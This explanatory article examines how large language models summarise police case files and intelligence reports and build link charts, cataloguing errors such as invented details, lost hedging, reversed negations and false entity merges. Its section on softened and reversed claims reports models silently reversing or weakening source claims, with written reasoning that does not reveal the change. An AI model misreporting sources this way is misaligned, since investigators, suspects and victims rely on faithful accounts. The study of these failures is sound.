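# LLM-Written Summaries in Intelligence and Criminal Investigation

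## How case files and intelligence reports are made, and where a language model enters

Police forces and intelligence agencies collect far more material than their decision-makers can read, so somebody has to summarize it. Until recently, an officer or an analyst always wrote the summary. Now a large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large amounts of text that produces text in reply to an instruction, can write the draft. Some police forces are already testing this.

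The source record is the original material, such as a recording, statement, message or intelligence report. A case summary is a short account of an investigation for someone who must make a decision without reading the whole file. The harm a mistake in the summary can do depends largely on who reads the summary next and whether that person also sees the source record.

### The police file in England and Wales

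*Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) divides the criminal justice process in England and Wales into eight stages: community policing, intelligence, investigation, the charging decision, trial or guilty plea, sentencing, prison and parole, and probation. Intelligence here means information that people give to the police, or that police collect, and that starts or supports an investigation.

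*Joint case building by the police and Crown Prosecution Service* (2025), by the CPS and police inspectorates, HMCPSI and HMICFRS, traces a case from the first report to the first hearing. A 999 call leaves an audio recording and an incident log. The "officer in the case" then gathers statements, body-worn video, CCTV, phone data and forensic results, which often sit on separate computer systems. Many officers were investigating 25 to 30 crimes at once. In 28.3% of the 120 files that inspectors examined, the officer in the case had changed since the original allocation. Some of those changes were only administrative, but the person who writes the summary may well never have met the witness.

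Two forms, the MG11 witness statement and the MG5 case summary, contain most of the written account. An officer normally drafts the MG11 from what the witness says, and the witness signs it. According to the Home Office's *Criminal casefiles* (2025), the defence receives the MG5 before the first hearing, and it forms the basis of the prosecution case if the defendant pleads guilty. A Digital Case File, made of preset data fields, will eventually replace these forms, but its rollout has been slow.

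The written rules for an MG5 are strict. The Criminal Justice Unit's *How to complete the MG5* (2015) requires an "objective, fair and balanced" summary that sets out events in date order and gives the evidence for each element of the offence. Officers must copy the exact words of any admission and leave out their own opinions and any reference to intelligence. A supervisor then certifies that the form accurately summarises the available evidence. The guide also warns officers not to write "refer to the statements" when they ask for compensation, because the court's file may not contain the statements.

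Police can charge less serious offences themselves. A CPS prosecutor decides whether to charge the rest, asking first whether a court is more likely than not to convict and then whether a prosecution is in the public interest. The prosecutor has three hours to decide if the suspect is in custody and 28 days otherwise.

Prosecutors decide whether to charge without seeing all the evidence. Under the Crown Prosecution Service's *Director’s Guidance on Charging, sixth edition, December 2020* (2020), police send "key evidence", meaning whatever proves the elements of the offence or undermines the suspect's explanation. Police can leave out a witness who only repeats a key witness's account, provided the case summary explains the omitted witness's role. Prosecutors must never ask for a "full file". For video, they get the relevant extracts and an officer's summary with counter times. In exceptional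 circumstances, they can decide on an officer's written description alone and watch the footage within seven days of charge. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Director’s Guidance on Charging, seventh edition* (2026), dated November, may have changed some of these details. Police Professional's *CPS issues new guidance to speed up hate crime prosecutions* (2026) reported that in May the CPS had already loosened its requirements for hate crimes, letting prosecutors charge before police have gathered all the supporting material.

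After charge, the court and the defence receive a bundle with the charges, the case summary, key witness statements and the defendant's previous convictions. If the police brought the charge themselves and expect a guilty plea, the sixth edition requires statements only where they are needed to explain or supplement the summary, or where reading them may affect the sentence. Calder and colleagues cite official figures showing that defendants plead guilty in 73% of magistrates' court cases and 61% of Crown Court cases. At trial, the witness gives evidence and the defence can cross-examine on any difference from the MG11. After a guilty plea, the evidence usually isn't tested this way, and the court may rely mainly on the MG5 for the facts when sentencing.

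That leaves the supervisor as an important check, but this check was already weak before LLMs were used. HMCPSI and HMICFRS found supervisors' comments in 78.3% of files, and judged that the comments added value in 55.3% of cases. The other comments often just repeated the facts. The inspectors judged that supervisors should have rejected 59.7% of files for falling short of the national standard, but supervisors rejected 38.7%.

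In the United States, the police report is both the officer's own narrative and the summary that others use. The Federation of American Scientists, in *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, describes it as generally the only written record of an arrest or a reported crime. It can influence whether prosecutors charge someone. Officers who testify months or years later typically go back to it for the details, so they can repeat an error in the report as their own recollection.

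### From raw reporting to a finished assessment

The U.S. Intelligence Community's *How the IC Works* sets out six steps for producing intelligence. In planning, policymakers and officials decide what they need to know. In collection, agencies gather intercepted messages, satellite images, published material and reports from human sources. This material is called "raw" intelligence because nobody has yet thoroughly examined or evaluated it. In processing, staff make it usable by decoding messages, translating broadcasts and putting human-source reports into a form and context that others can follow. The CIA gives a translated document and a description of a satellite photo as examples of the results.

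Analysts then weigh the reports against each other, add context and write "finished" intelligence, which contains judgements about what events mean and sometimes alternative scenarios. It is then disseminated to policymakers and military leaders, for example in the President's Daily Brief. Evaluation continues throughout the process. In practice, the process is less orderly, and an impatient policymaker may take a raw report without waiting for the analysis.

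The policymaker normally reads only the assessment. The analyst may not have seen the original either, and may have worked from a translation or a colleague's write-up. An LLM can enter at processing, where it translates or condenses single reports, and again at analysis, where it drafts across many of them. A mistake made in processing looks like ordinary source material by the time it reaches the analyst. Intelligence work also has no defence lawyer whose job is to find such mistakes.

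### What the model does with a record

Suppose an officer gives an LLM a witness interview and asks for a summary in date order. The instruction and the interview make up the prompt. The software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model calculates how probable each possible next token is, given the prompt and any summary text already written. The software picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the calculation until the summary is complete.

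The probabilities come from training, in which developers adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts text well. Putting an interview in the prompt shifts these probabilities strongly towards the interview's content, so most of a summary usually matches its source. But nothing in the basic procedure ties each sentence to a particular line of the record. General language patterns learned in training also still affect the output, so a phrase common in police statements can appear where it does not belong. LLM output that is false or unsupported by its sources is usually called hallucination.

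A language model normally chooses tokens partly at random, so it can summarize the same interview differently on different days. The wording of the instruction also changes the summary. Some tools therefore fix the wording in advance, while others let each officer type a request. Calder and colleagues expect most police tools to run on general commercial models, with little or no extra training on police material.

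A single interview fits in a prompt, but the files from a large investigation may not. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) deals with this by searching a document store for passages that seem relevant to the question and placing them in the prompt. The model then answers from those passages, often with citations. This lets the model use documents that were not in its training data. It also reduces hallucination but does not eliminate it, because the search can miss the right document and the model can misuse what the search returns. If the search misses the one statement that clears a suspect, the answer may match every passage the model received and still mislead the officer who reads it.

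### Faithful is not the same as true

A summary is faithful if its source records support everything in it, whether or not those records are true. Suppose a witness says that a blue van drove off, but the van was green. A summary that says "The witness saw a blue van" is faithful despite the witness's mistake. If it instead says the witness described a green van, it is unfaithful, even though it gives the van's actual colour. The unfaithful summary is arguably more dangerous, because it hides a weakness in the witness's evidence that the defence is entitled to explore.

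ADA, a tool that drafts MG11 statements from interviews, produced unfaithful text when Hertfordshire Constabulary tried it out. Calder and colleagues report that one draft described a woman as being "of average height" with brown hair, though nobody had described her in the interview. She may well have had brown hair, but the detail did not belong in a witness statement because the witness had not said it.

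The opposite failure is an accurate summary of a false source. West Midlands Police's intelligence on Maccabi Tel Aviv football fans included a match that Microsoft's Copilot had invented, and any later summary of that intelligence could have accurately repeated the error. Comparing a summary with its sources will catch the brown hair, but to catch the invented match, somebody has to check the source itself.

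### Four different jobs

The term "AI summaries" covers at least four jobs that police and analysts give language models, and a good result on one is weak evidence of how well a model will do the others.

A speech-recognition model usually does most of the transcription. Sometimes an LLM then tidies the wording or sorts out who was speaking, which can introduce new errors. In principle, it is simple to check the transcript against the recording.

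Summarising a single record also requires the model to select what to leave out, and the right selection depends on what the reader has to decide. A reviewer can still check the summary by reading one document.

Summarising many records is harder than summarising one, both because there is more to read and because the records have to be related to each other. The summary must either resolve questions such as whether the "Danny" in a message is the "Daniel" in a statement, and which account should come first when two witnesses disagree, or state that they are unresolved. To check the summary properly, a reviewer has to read the whole set, which is the work the tool was supposed to save.

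Proposing links means suggesting that people, phones, places or events are connected. The tool may suggest a connection that no single record contains. For example, one report gives a phone number, another puts a man near a burglary, and the tool suggests that the phone was his. Both reports can be accurate and the link still wrong. Readers have to judge the inference itself, because no sentence in the file states the link.

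The best-studied tools transcribe a single encounter and write it up, either as a report from body-camera audio or as a statement from an interview. Studies of these tools don't show how well a model summarizes many records or finds links among them.

### Fifteen tasks and seventeen risks

Calder and colleagues identified 15 tasks for which police could use LLMs within about five years, and asked how that might affect a case. They drew on the research literature and a survey of AI tools in UK policing.

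| Stage | Tasks an LLM-based tool could do |
|---|---|
| Community policing | Answer officers' questions about policy, using RAG |
| Intelligence | Summarise documents; summarise charts and other graphics; summarise video; search video for a person or object; redact material |
| Investigation | Transcribe interviews; translate transcripts; suggest interview questions; draft witness statements (MG11); pick out key words; find where statements corroborate each other; list points to prove that a statement does not cover; fill in risk assessments |
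| Charging decision | Draft the police report (MG5) |

The investigation stage has the most entries partly because many current trials concern interviews and statements. The map doesn't include link charts, and the nearest task is finding corroboration between statements, so the map is a better guide to summaries than to links.

The 17 risks fall into four groups. Seven concern outputs: omissions and additions, inaccuracy, outdated content, unsuitable style, misread dialect or idiom, social bias, and leftover drafts that the prosecution may have to disclose. Three concern inputs: badly designed prompts, deliberate attacks through prompts, and leaks of sensitive information. Two concern evaluation: there is no single correct summary to compare against, and no agreed test for police tools. Five concern engineering: unreliable performance, unrecorded versions and settings, suppliers that disappear,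 tools that take in one another's output, and a shortage of experts who could explain a tool in court.

Calder and colleagues list hazards with 42 examples, most of which describe what could happen. They give no error rates. The list is useful because they trace each hazard to the decision it could distort. They distinguish two kinds of harm: a case may proceed when it should not, or stop when it should have continued.

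The same mistake can lead to a wrongful charge or let a guilty person go free. Suppose a tool adds a detail to a witness statement. The detail may make a weak case look strong enough to charge someone the police should have left alone. But if the case was already strong, the defence may discover the addition and use it to cast doubt on an honest witness, and a guilty defendant may go free. Omissions can also have either effect, depending on whether the missing fact helped the suspect or the prosecution. Some errors may have intermediate results, such as a charge for a lesser offence than the evidence supported.

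An omission leaves a case worse off when an officer would otherwise have read the whole file. But if a video search misses some frames of a cyclist in footage that nobody would have had time to watch, the police still have more than they would have had without the search.

The longest chain that Calder and colleagues trace begins with an invented detail in a witness statement. The detail passes into the case summary, the defendant pleads guilty, and the prosecution relies on the summary at sentencing. The sentence may then be too harsh or too lenient, and the detail can also affect the offender's later risk assessment, prison category and parole.

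## How a machine-written summary departs from its sources

A body-camera recording can go through half a dozen programs before anyone reads a summary of it. They transcribe the speech, label the speakers, and translate, search, condense and rewrite the text. Each program normally works from the previous one's output, not from the recording, so an early mistake tends to stay in the text while later programs add others.

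### Sound, speakers and translation

Speech recognition matches sounds to likely words, so it is less reliable when the sound is poor or when the neighbouring words give little clue to the next one, as with surnames and number plates. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, tested Form One, a form-filling tool from the body-camera company Axon. Officers complained that it got names and plates wrong even when people had stated them clearly on camera. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) recounts these complaints, which Forbes found in police emails, and Axon's reply that Lafayette had early access to the tool. ACLU of Oregon cites customer reports that Axon's report-writing product does worse on long interviews, pursuits and traffic accidents, and with background radio chatter.

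Speech recognition can also produce words that nobody spoke. An addition, meaning content with no basis in the source, can therefore be in the transcript before the language model starts. A faithful summary of that transcript may still give a false account of the recording. The civil-liberties group ACLU (2024) pointed out that speech-recognition errors may compound the ones a language model makes when it writes the report.

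Sometimes a summary includes words that are on the recording but have nothing to do with the incident. In December 2025, an AI-written report for police in Heber City, Utah, described an officer turning into a frog. The officer's body camera had picked up the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background, and the software included its dialogue in the report, according to Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026). The department was testing two tools, Code Four and Draft One, and the original story, FOX 13 News' *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer*, doesn't identify which one produced the line. This error is easy to spot, but dialogue from a crime drama might have added a plausible threat or confession to the report.

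The software also has to work out who said what, which is called speaker diarisation. This is difficult when people interrupt each other or several talk in one room, and a mistake can merge two speakers into one. Suppose an officer asks a suspect about a knife, and the suspect's brother answers, "Yeah, that was mine." If the software labels the brother's answer as the suspect's, the transcript contains a confession, even though every word is correct. Calder and colleagues warn that an LLM used to tidy up the transcript can introduce more errors than it fixes if developers haven't trained it for the job.

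Translation can add a detail that the speaker never gave, such as someone's gender. The Turkish pronoun "o" means both "he" and "she", so a tool will normally translate "o bana vurdu" as either "he hit me" or "she hit me". A tool may also tone down an insult or mistranslate slang. Calder and colleagues note that local expressions for people, their roles or illegal goods may be rendered wrongly or left out. They see a similar risk with children, people with learning difficulties and people who speak English as a second language. Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed (2026), in *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models*, found that models were consistently less faithful in Arabic than in English, both in answering questions and in summarising. They tested older models, so the gap may since have narrowed.

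### Searching, condensing and rewriting

RAG tools usually cut documents into short passages before searching them, and a passage can lose context a reader needs. Suppose a witness statement begins "This is what Karen told me" and continues, two pages later, "He kept a gun in the car." If the search returns only the later page, the model may report that the witness saw the gun. This error is lost attribution, in which a summary presents one person's claim as fact or as someone else's evidence.

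Every summary leaves things out. An omission is an error when the missing fact matters to the decision, and this is more likely when the instruction is vague, because the model has less information about what the reader needs. Qualifying phrases such as "I think" or "it looked like" are especially easy to lose because a sentence still makes sense without them, but "I think it was Danny" is much weaker evidence than "It was Danny". This error is called lost hedging. Condensing can also merge events, so that a shove on Tuesday and a threat on Thursday become a single attack.

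A machine-written summary can drop a negation and state the opposite of its source. *AI is writing police reports* (Fradella and White, 2026) recounts a test, reported by Australia's ABC News in October 2026, in which an officer tried Draft One, Axon's tool for writing police reports from body-camera audio, on a past case. The draft stated that someone with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life. When the officer checked the footage, the woman had said there were "no threats or anything like that".

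Speech recognition may have missed the word "no", or the language model may have garbled a correct transcript. A missing "no" probably isn't the whole explanation, because the woman's quoted words don't mention her life. The usual patterns of police writing may also have contributed, since a police report that mentions both a concealed gun and threats normally does so because somebody made threats.

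Rewriting an account changes its order and style. People rarely tell a story from beginning to end. A witness might say, "He punched me. Well, I'd pushed him before that." A tool that turns the interview into a chronological MG11 witness statement must work out the sequence. If it puts the punch before the push, the man who threw the punch may lose the basis of a self-defence argument.

Commercial LLMs can also drop or soften swearing and abuse when they rewrite a source, because of the safeguards their developers build in. Calder and colleagues point out that the exact words may be essential to proving an offence, or may matter because a suspect said them on arrest. If a summary replaces a racial slur with "offensive language", for example, the prosecutor may not realise that the offence could be racially aggravated. Calder and colleagues also worry that an LLM could make several officers'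 statements almost identical, which a defence lawyer could present as collusion, and that it could reduce a victim's distress to neutral prose.

### When another tool reuses the text

One tool's output may become another tool's source. For example, one tool may turn a transcript into a witness statement, another may use the statement in a case summary, and an officer may later ask a chatbot questions about the summary. The summary may mix the witness's own words with details an earlier tool inferred, without marking which is which. It may also repeat a detail that a tool invented in the statement, and a reader could mistake the repetition for corroboration.

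*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) measured how errors build up when models repeatedly edit the same document. It tested 19 models on long series of edits to documents from 52 professional fields. After 20 interactions, even Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4 had corrupted an average of 25% of the content. The damage was concentrated in a small number of severe errors, and the models gave no sign that they had made them.

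That experiment tested editing rather than summarising, and a police file would normally go through far fewer rounds, so 25% is not an estimate for case files. The result is still a reason to go back to the recording or the signed statement at each stage instead of feeding one draft into the next.

### A worked example

Consider three short, fictional reports about a man called Craig Doyle:

- Call log, 3 March: Mrs Shah says her neighbour told her that Craig Doyle sells tablets from a garage behind Mill Lane. She has not seen this herself.
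- Patrol note, 5 March: At 21:40 I saw two men by a grey Ford Focus at the Mill Lane garages. One may have been Craig Doyle, but it was too dark to be sure. I did not recognise the other.
- Statement of Adam Reed, 9 March: On 1 March Liam Porter said to me, "I'll kill you if you don't pay." Craig Doyle was there but he never threatened me. He told Liam to leave it.

An officer asks an LLM to summarize them and gets this:

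> Craig Doyle deals drugs from a garage behind Mill Lane. On 5 March police saw him there with Liam Porter, handing over a package beside a grey Ford Focus. Doyle and Porter later threatened Adam Reed over a drug debt.

| Words in the summary | What the reports support | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| "Craig Doyle deals" | Mrs Shah's neighbour told her so, and she has not seen it | Lost attribution |
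| "drugs" | Tablets of an unknown kind | Addition |
| "police saw him" | The officer thought one man might be Doyle | Lost hedging |
| "with Liam Porter" | The officer did not recognise the second man | Merged people |
| "handing over a package" | No report mentions a package | Addition |
| "later" | The threat came four days before the sighting | Wrong order of time |
| "Doyle and Porter" threatened Reed | Reed said that Doyle never threatened him | Reversed negation |
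| "threatened" | Porter said "I'll kill you" | Cleaned-up language |
| "over a drug debt" | Porter demanded payment, but Reed did not say what for | Addition |
| (nothing) | Doyle told Porter to leave it | Omission |

A current model would be very unlikely to make ten errors in 40 words, but a summary like this would be hard to catch at a glance because the names, date, place and car all appear in the reports. The errors also fit together into a familiar story. The reports contain a rumour, an uncertain sighting and a man trying to calm somebody down, while the summary describes a dealer who threatens people who owe money. Yet it also understates the case against Porter, because threatening to kill somebody is a specific offence in England and Wales.

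### Why longer summaries are riskier

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of getting each statement wrong, and a summary contains 40 statements. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 40 are right is 0.99 multiplied by itself 40 times, or about 67%. The chance of at least one error is therefore

1 − 0.99^40 ≈ 0.33, or about 33%.

If each statement in a summary independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is just under 10% with ten statements and about 63% with 100. For a 40-statement summary to have only a 5% chance of any error, the model could get no more than about one statement in 780 wrong. The risk grows when summaries are reused. If three tools in a row each had a 1% chance of corrupting each of the 40 statements, and nobody corrected anything along the way, the chance of at least one error would be about 70%.

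Treating errors as independent is a simplification, because they tend to come in groups. If speech recognition mishears a surname, the name may be wrong in every sentence that uses it. A language model also builds each sentence on the text it has already produced, so it may write several more sentences consistent with an early mistake. At an error rate of 1%, 40 statements contain 0.4 errors on average. If errors always came in groups of four, only one summary in ten would contain any, but each of those would contain four. The error rate also varies between statements, and a model is more likely to misstate which of two brothers held the knife than the name of the street.

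The calculation doesn't count omissions, since a missing fact isn't one of the 40 statements. This matters when choosing a summary's length, because a shorter summary gives the model fewer chances to say something false but has less room for facts that could clear a suspect. In tests on older models, Alotaibi and colleagues found that simple constraints such as length limits reduced unfaithfulness by up to 30%.

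### How often current models get it wrong

The best-known measurements come from Vectara, a company that sells AI search software. Each model on its leaderboard summarizes a set of articles, and an automatic detector estimates what share of the summaries contain something the article doesn't support. On the original test, the detector flagged only 0.7% of summaries from Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.8% from OpenAI's o3-mini-high, two of the best models, according to an August 2025 copy of the leaderboard on Ecosyste.ms.

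Vectara then introduced a larger and much harder test. According to DEV.co's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, it uses more than 7,700 articles, ranging from 50 to 24,000 words. Intelligibberish's *The Hallucination Showdown* (2026) gives scores of 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 as of March 2026. Because the two tests use different articles, the rise from about 1% to about 10% doesn't mean that models got worse. It suggests that a good score on easy articles is a poor guide to performance on hard ones.

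These rates are the percentage of summaries, not statements, that contain an error. If a typical summary on the newer test contained ten statements, which is only a guess, a rate of 10.4% would mean that roughly 1.1% of statements contained an error. The 1% in the calculation above is therefore plausible for models from early 2026. Newer models may do better, but the leaderboard takes time to include them. In May, CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026* listed Claude Opus 4.8 as too recent to have a score.

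A bigger problem is the detector's accuracy. Zhang, Wang and Meng (2025), in *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model*, ran Vectara's detector on a standard set of summaries. It caught only 32% of the unfaithful ones and wrongly flagged about 21% of the faithful ones. It gave each summary a single overall score, so one wrong sentence among mostly correct ones barely lowered the score. Such an error matters in a case summary, where one missing "not" can reverse the evidence. Vectara has updated the detector since August 2025, and the newer version may do better. Still, I would treat the leaderboard as a rough ranking of models, not as a measure of how many summaries contain an error.

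Models have improved most clearly at not inventing evidence. *HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani, last updated August 2026) asked models 204 questions about a figure that a long document did not contain. Claude Fable 5, working as an agent, correctly reported every time that the figure wasn't there. GPT-5.5 did so 98.1% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6%, but Claude Opus 4.8 only 81.4%. This progress is useful because police officers often ask similar questions, such as what a witness said about a knife when the witness never mentioned one. However, a model can pass this test and still leave out a hedge or merge two people into one.

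Unsupported claims remain common in summaries of specialist material. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,800 summaries of 200 clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers. Unsupported claims were the main fault for all three models. Each trial record is a single, orderly document, and none of these tests measures how well a model summarizes a case file made up of many separate records.

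### Softened and reversed claims

Some departures come from the way developers train models to be safe and helpful. To measure this, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) built 940 pairs of short documents for *Emergent Unfaithfulness*. Both documents in a pair used the same template and presented a claim as the conclusion of a large study, but one made a claim that fits what models have learned and the other made a conflicting claim. A faithful summary would report either claim as written, and adding a separate disclaimer would not lower the model's score.

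Claude Sonnet 4.6 faithfully summarized about 99% of the documents with a claim that fitted, but only 66.7% of those with a conflicting claim. When the prompt told it to reason before summarizing, it faithfully summarized only 10.3% of the documents with a conflicting claim, often because it treated the document as a parody or a thought experiment. Other unfaithful summaries weakened "confirmed" to "claims" or inserted words such as "debunked" that the source did not contain.

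The type of failure matters as much as the rate. On safety-related topics, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly failed by refusing to write the summary, which an officer would notice. Tulu-3 70B, an open model, silently reversed the claim in 46.9% of cases, up from 6.2% before a training stage that teaches the model which of two answers to prefer. A reader of a reversed summary would believe the opposite of what the source said. The model's written reasoning may not reveal the change either. When GPT-4o failed, its reasoning typically covered structure and style but not the change to the claim.

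Most of a case file is probably less vulnerable to this. A model has no learned view about details such as the color of a van, and when asked directly for a summary, every model was faithful at least 86.6% of the time on political, historical and unsettled scientific questions. The risk is greater for an analyst who needs an accurate summary of extremist propaganda or a conspiracy theory. Even then, real reports usually attribute a false claim to someone, which may make it easier for a model to report than a false claim presented as a scientific finding.

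A summary can also mislead through emphasis alone. Calder and colleagues cite research on health care records in which summaries emphasized different things depending on the patient's gender, and they warn that police summaries could have the same problem. A model could also, they write, reproduce victim-blaming language from its training text or from officers' own statements. A summary of an assault that opens with how much the victim had drunk could change how a prosecutor sees the case, even if every statement in it is true.

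### What retrieval and citations can fix

RAG reduces invented content, but the gain can be small. When Williams added retrieval from a database of medical research, the automatic faithfulness score rose by only 0.013. The improvement was statistically significant, but a reader would be unlikely to notice it.

In police work, retrieval can introduce a new error by attributing one witness's information to another. If a tool searches the whole case file while drafting one witness's statement, it may add an accurate detail that only another witness gave. Checking the statement against the whole file would not catch the error, because the detail is there. Two accounts that should be independent would then appear to agree.

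Citations make checking faster because an officer can click on a sentence and read the passage behind it instead of searching the whole file. The startup Longeye makes an AI that searches jail calls, interviews and police footage. Its chief executive, Guillaume Delepine, told Axios that the company advises police to use the chatbot to find the important moment in the evidence and take that moment to court. This is a sensible way to use a tool that makes mistakes, because the court gets the recording rather than the tool's description of it.

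A citation helps only if someone opens it and the passage supports the sentence. In the worked example, "Craig Doyle deals drugs" could cite Mrs Shah's call. The citation would be genuine and relevant, and it might make the sentence more convincing to a hurried reader, but the call log contains only second-hand gossip. A cited transcript can also be wrong, and the officer then has to listen to the recording to find the error.

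Omissions are the hardest errors to catch by checking citations. The summary doesn't mention that Doyle told Porter to leave Reed alone, so there is no citation for it to click on. An officer could check every citation and still not learn of it without reading the rest of Reed's statement.

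## How false connections enter a link analysis

Link analysis charts people, phones, places and events as points and joins them with lines that show relations such as "called", "owns" or "was seen with". Investigators have long drawn these charts by hand, but an LLM can now build one from the files and store it as a knowledge graph, a database of the points and the relations between them.

### From text to chart

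A false connection can enter at any step in building or using a knowledge graph. *KEA Explain* (2025) divides construction into three steps: finding the entities in a text, working out which mentions refer to the same entity, and extracting the relations between entities. A tool for investigators also has to merge mentions across documents, store the graph, retrieve the part relevant to a question, and describe it in prose.

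Entities are the people, places, vehicles and other things that become points on the chart. In *CORE-KG*, Meher, Domeniconi and Correa-Cabrera (2025) had an LLM build graphs from US court opinions on human smuggling. The basic version of the software labelled a verdict as a smuggled item and a magistrate judge as an organization. An analyst would probably notice those mistakes, but a missing entity is harder to spot. In the fictional reports about Craig Doyle, the rumour about tablets came from Mrs Shah's neighbour, who is not named in the file. If the tool charts only named people, Mrs Shah appears to be the source.

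The model then has to work out what each pronoun, nickname and description refers to, which is called coreference resolution. Meher, Domeniconi and Correa-Cabrera point out in *LINK-KG* (2025) that "the driver" can mean the defendant in one sentence and a patrol agent in another. If the model treats the two as one person, the chart attributes the agent's movements and contacts to the defendant.

LINK-KG deals with this by keeping a list of names and the descriptions that go with them. An LLM replaces the descriptions in the opinion with names, and the next step extracts relations from the rewritten text. This reduces duplicates, but it can also hide a guess about whom a description refers to. Someone who traces a link back only to the rewritten text will read that a named man drove the truck, even if the judge wrote only "the driver".

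In one case, LINK-KG replaced "the passengers" with the names of a defendant and the driver, plus "and others". Meher and colleagues present this as a success. But a driver isn't normally a passenger, though the court may have used the word loosely. In a smuggling case, the difference between driver and passenger can distinguish a smuggler from someone being smuggled.

Entity resolution means deciding whether two mentions refer to the same person, phone, vehicle or place. If a tool wrongly merges two people, each appears to have the other's contacts. Pakistan's list of proscribed persons includes two men called Khalid Mehmood, with different fathers and national identity numbers. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) reports that a rule-based matching program gave the two men a match score of 0.98, close to the maximum.

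A false merge also affects everyone the two men know. If each has five contacts and they have none in common, the merge makes 25 pairs of people appear to share an acquaintance, and the merged man may look like the centre of a network.

The opposite error splits one person in two. In one smuggling case, the basic software gave the main defendant two points, "Y." and "A.Y.", so neither showed all of the defendant's connections. Similar spelling doesn't establish whether two names belong to the same person. *MediaGraph* (2026), a study of Indian news, notes that Bhupinder Singh and Bhupendra Singh are different people, while Lalu Prasad and Lalu Prasad Yadav are the same politician. *Structure-Guided Entity Resolution* (Chourasia, Kapoor and Patil, 2026) adds that names in Indian identity records vary because people transliterate them inconsistently between scripts.

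Relation extraction determines what the lines in a link chart mean. The crudest mistake is to treat people mentioned in the same record as associates. Mrs Shah and Craig Doyle both appear in the call log because she rang to report him, but a tool that makes this mistake would link her to him as an associate. A model can also reverse a relation. Adam Reed told police that Liam Porter had threatened him, and if the tool swaps their names, Reed will appear as a suspect instead of the victim.

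A relation can also lose the details that would let someone check it. *What to Make Sense of in the Era of LLM?* (Li, Bonepalli and Mohanty, 2026) describes a fictional terrorism file in which one person deposited cheques drawn on another's account. One analysis reduced this to "financial ties". An officer can ask a bank about a cheque, but "financial ties" could mean a loan, a wage or a shared electricity bill.

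Storing records as a graph can strip out their dates. Suppose a 2019 record lists Doyle as the owner of a grey Ford Focus, which he sold in 2022. If the stored relation is just "owns", the grey Focus that police saw at the garages looks like his.

Finally, the tool retrieves part of the graph and an LLM describes it. Retrieval may leave out an innocent explanation, such as that two men who phone each other every day are brothers. The description may call four people "a drug network" just because each knows the next. It may also include a relation that no record contains, such as "Doyle supplies Porter".

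### Are these two records the same person?

LLMs are much better at entity resolution than some older software, at least when they are given pairs that are already likely matches. Smith and colleagues tested them on pairs of records from OpenSanctions, an organization that combines sanctions lists and other public data. Its analysts had already labelled most of the pairs as matching or not. Of the matches GPT-4o reported, 98.8% were right, and it found 99.1% of the true matches. A rule-based program found slightly more of the true matches, but only 84.5% of the matches it reported were right. The LLMs had particular trouble recognising the same name in different scripts.

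A police force shouldn't expect the same precision on its own files. In the full dataset, 76.9% of the pairs were true matches, and a third of all pairs were automatic matches that followed from other decisions. The standard prompt also included instructions to assume a match unless the model found a conflict, and not to treat missing information as a difference. Those instructions may work for pairs a search has already selected. But a record containing only "Danny, Mill Lane" conflicts with almost nothing, so a model given the same prompt could merge it with any Danny in the area.

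A sparse record can also join two people whose full records would never match. *Entity Resolution in Practice* (2026) warns that one false match through such a "bridge" record can collapse separate groups of records into one. If "Danny, Mill Lane" matches both Daniel Price and Danny Okafor, the software may merge all three records as the same man.

False matches can also become more likely as a profile grows. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar*, showed LLMs some verified records of a French company and asked whether a new record belonged to it. Some of the new records came from different companies with similar names. Claude Sonnet 5 wrongly accepted 0.5% of these when it saw one verified record and 24.5% when it saw sixteen. It also accepted far more of the correct records, up from 11% to 71%, so the main change was that it accepted records on less evidence.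 With the model's reasoning turned on, the false match rate still rose from 4.5% to 25.0%.

Having one wrong record in a profile also made the model more likely to accept another. Han and colleagues replaced one of four correct records with a record from the wrong company, then offered the model a second record from the same wrong company. With reasoning on, Claude Sonnet 5 accepted the second record 24.5% of the time, compared with 13.2% when all four records were correct.

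The false match rate did not rise with profile size on Czech and Bulgarian records, where a single record with a full address was usually enough to identify the company. The study didn't test records about people, but nicknames and common names are weak evidence of identity, as the French company records were. If the false match rate rises with profile size for people too, the suspect with the largest file would have the most false matches.

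### Graphs built from smuggling cases

The smuggling studies are the published tests that come closest to building a link chart with an LLM for a criminal investigation. The researchers used an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, on opinions from US court cases filed between 1994 and 2024. They compared their systems with GraphRAG, a general tool for building knowledge graphs with an LLM. They counted duplicate points, which repeat something already on the chart, and irrelevant ones, such as "court" or "appeal".

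| Test | Duplicates with GraphRAG | Duplicates with the new system | Irrelevant points with GraphRAG | Irrelevant points with the new system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-KG, 20 opinions | 30.4% | 20.3% | 27.4% | 16.9% |
| LINK-KG, 7 short opinions | 27.0% | 10.6% | 23.6% | 12.3% |
| LINK-KG, 9 long opinions | 36.0% | 17.8% | 40.7% | 17.6% |

Longer documents produced messier charts. In the worst case, 109 of GraphRAG's 214 points were duplicates, compared with 21 of LINK-KG's 76. In *Inside CORE-KG*, Meher and Domeniconi (2025) removed parts of CORE-KG to see what each contributed. Removing coreference resolution raised the duplicate rate by 28%, and removing the detailed extraction prompt raised the rate of irrelevant points by 73%.

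The charts became tidier, but these numbers don't show whether they became more accurate. The researchers had no correct graph to compare with, and they didn't measure how many of the relations were true. Their duplicate count also misses false merges. A system that merged every person in a case into one point would have no duplicate people. Court opinions are probably also easier to chart than a live case file, because a judge has already put the events into a readable account.

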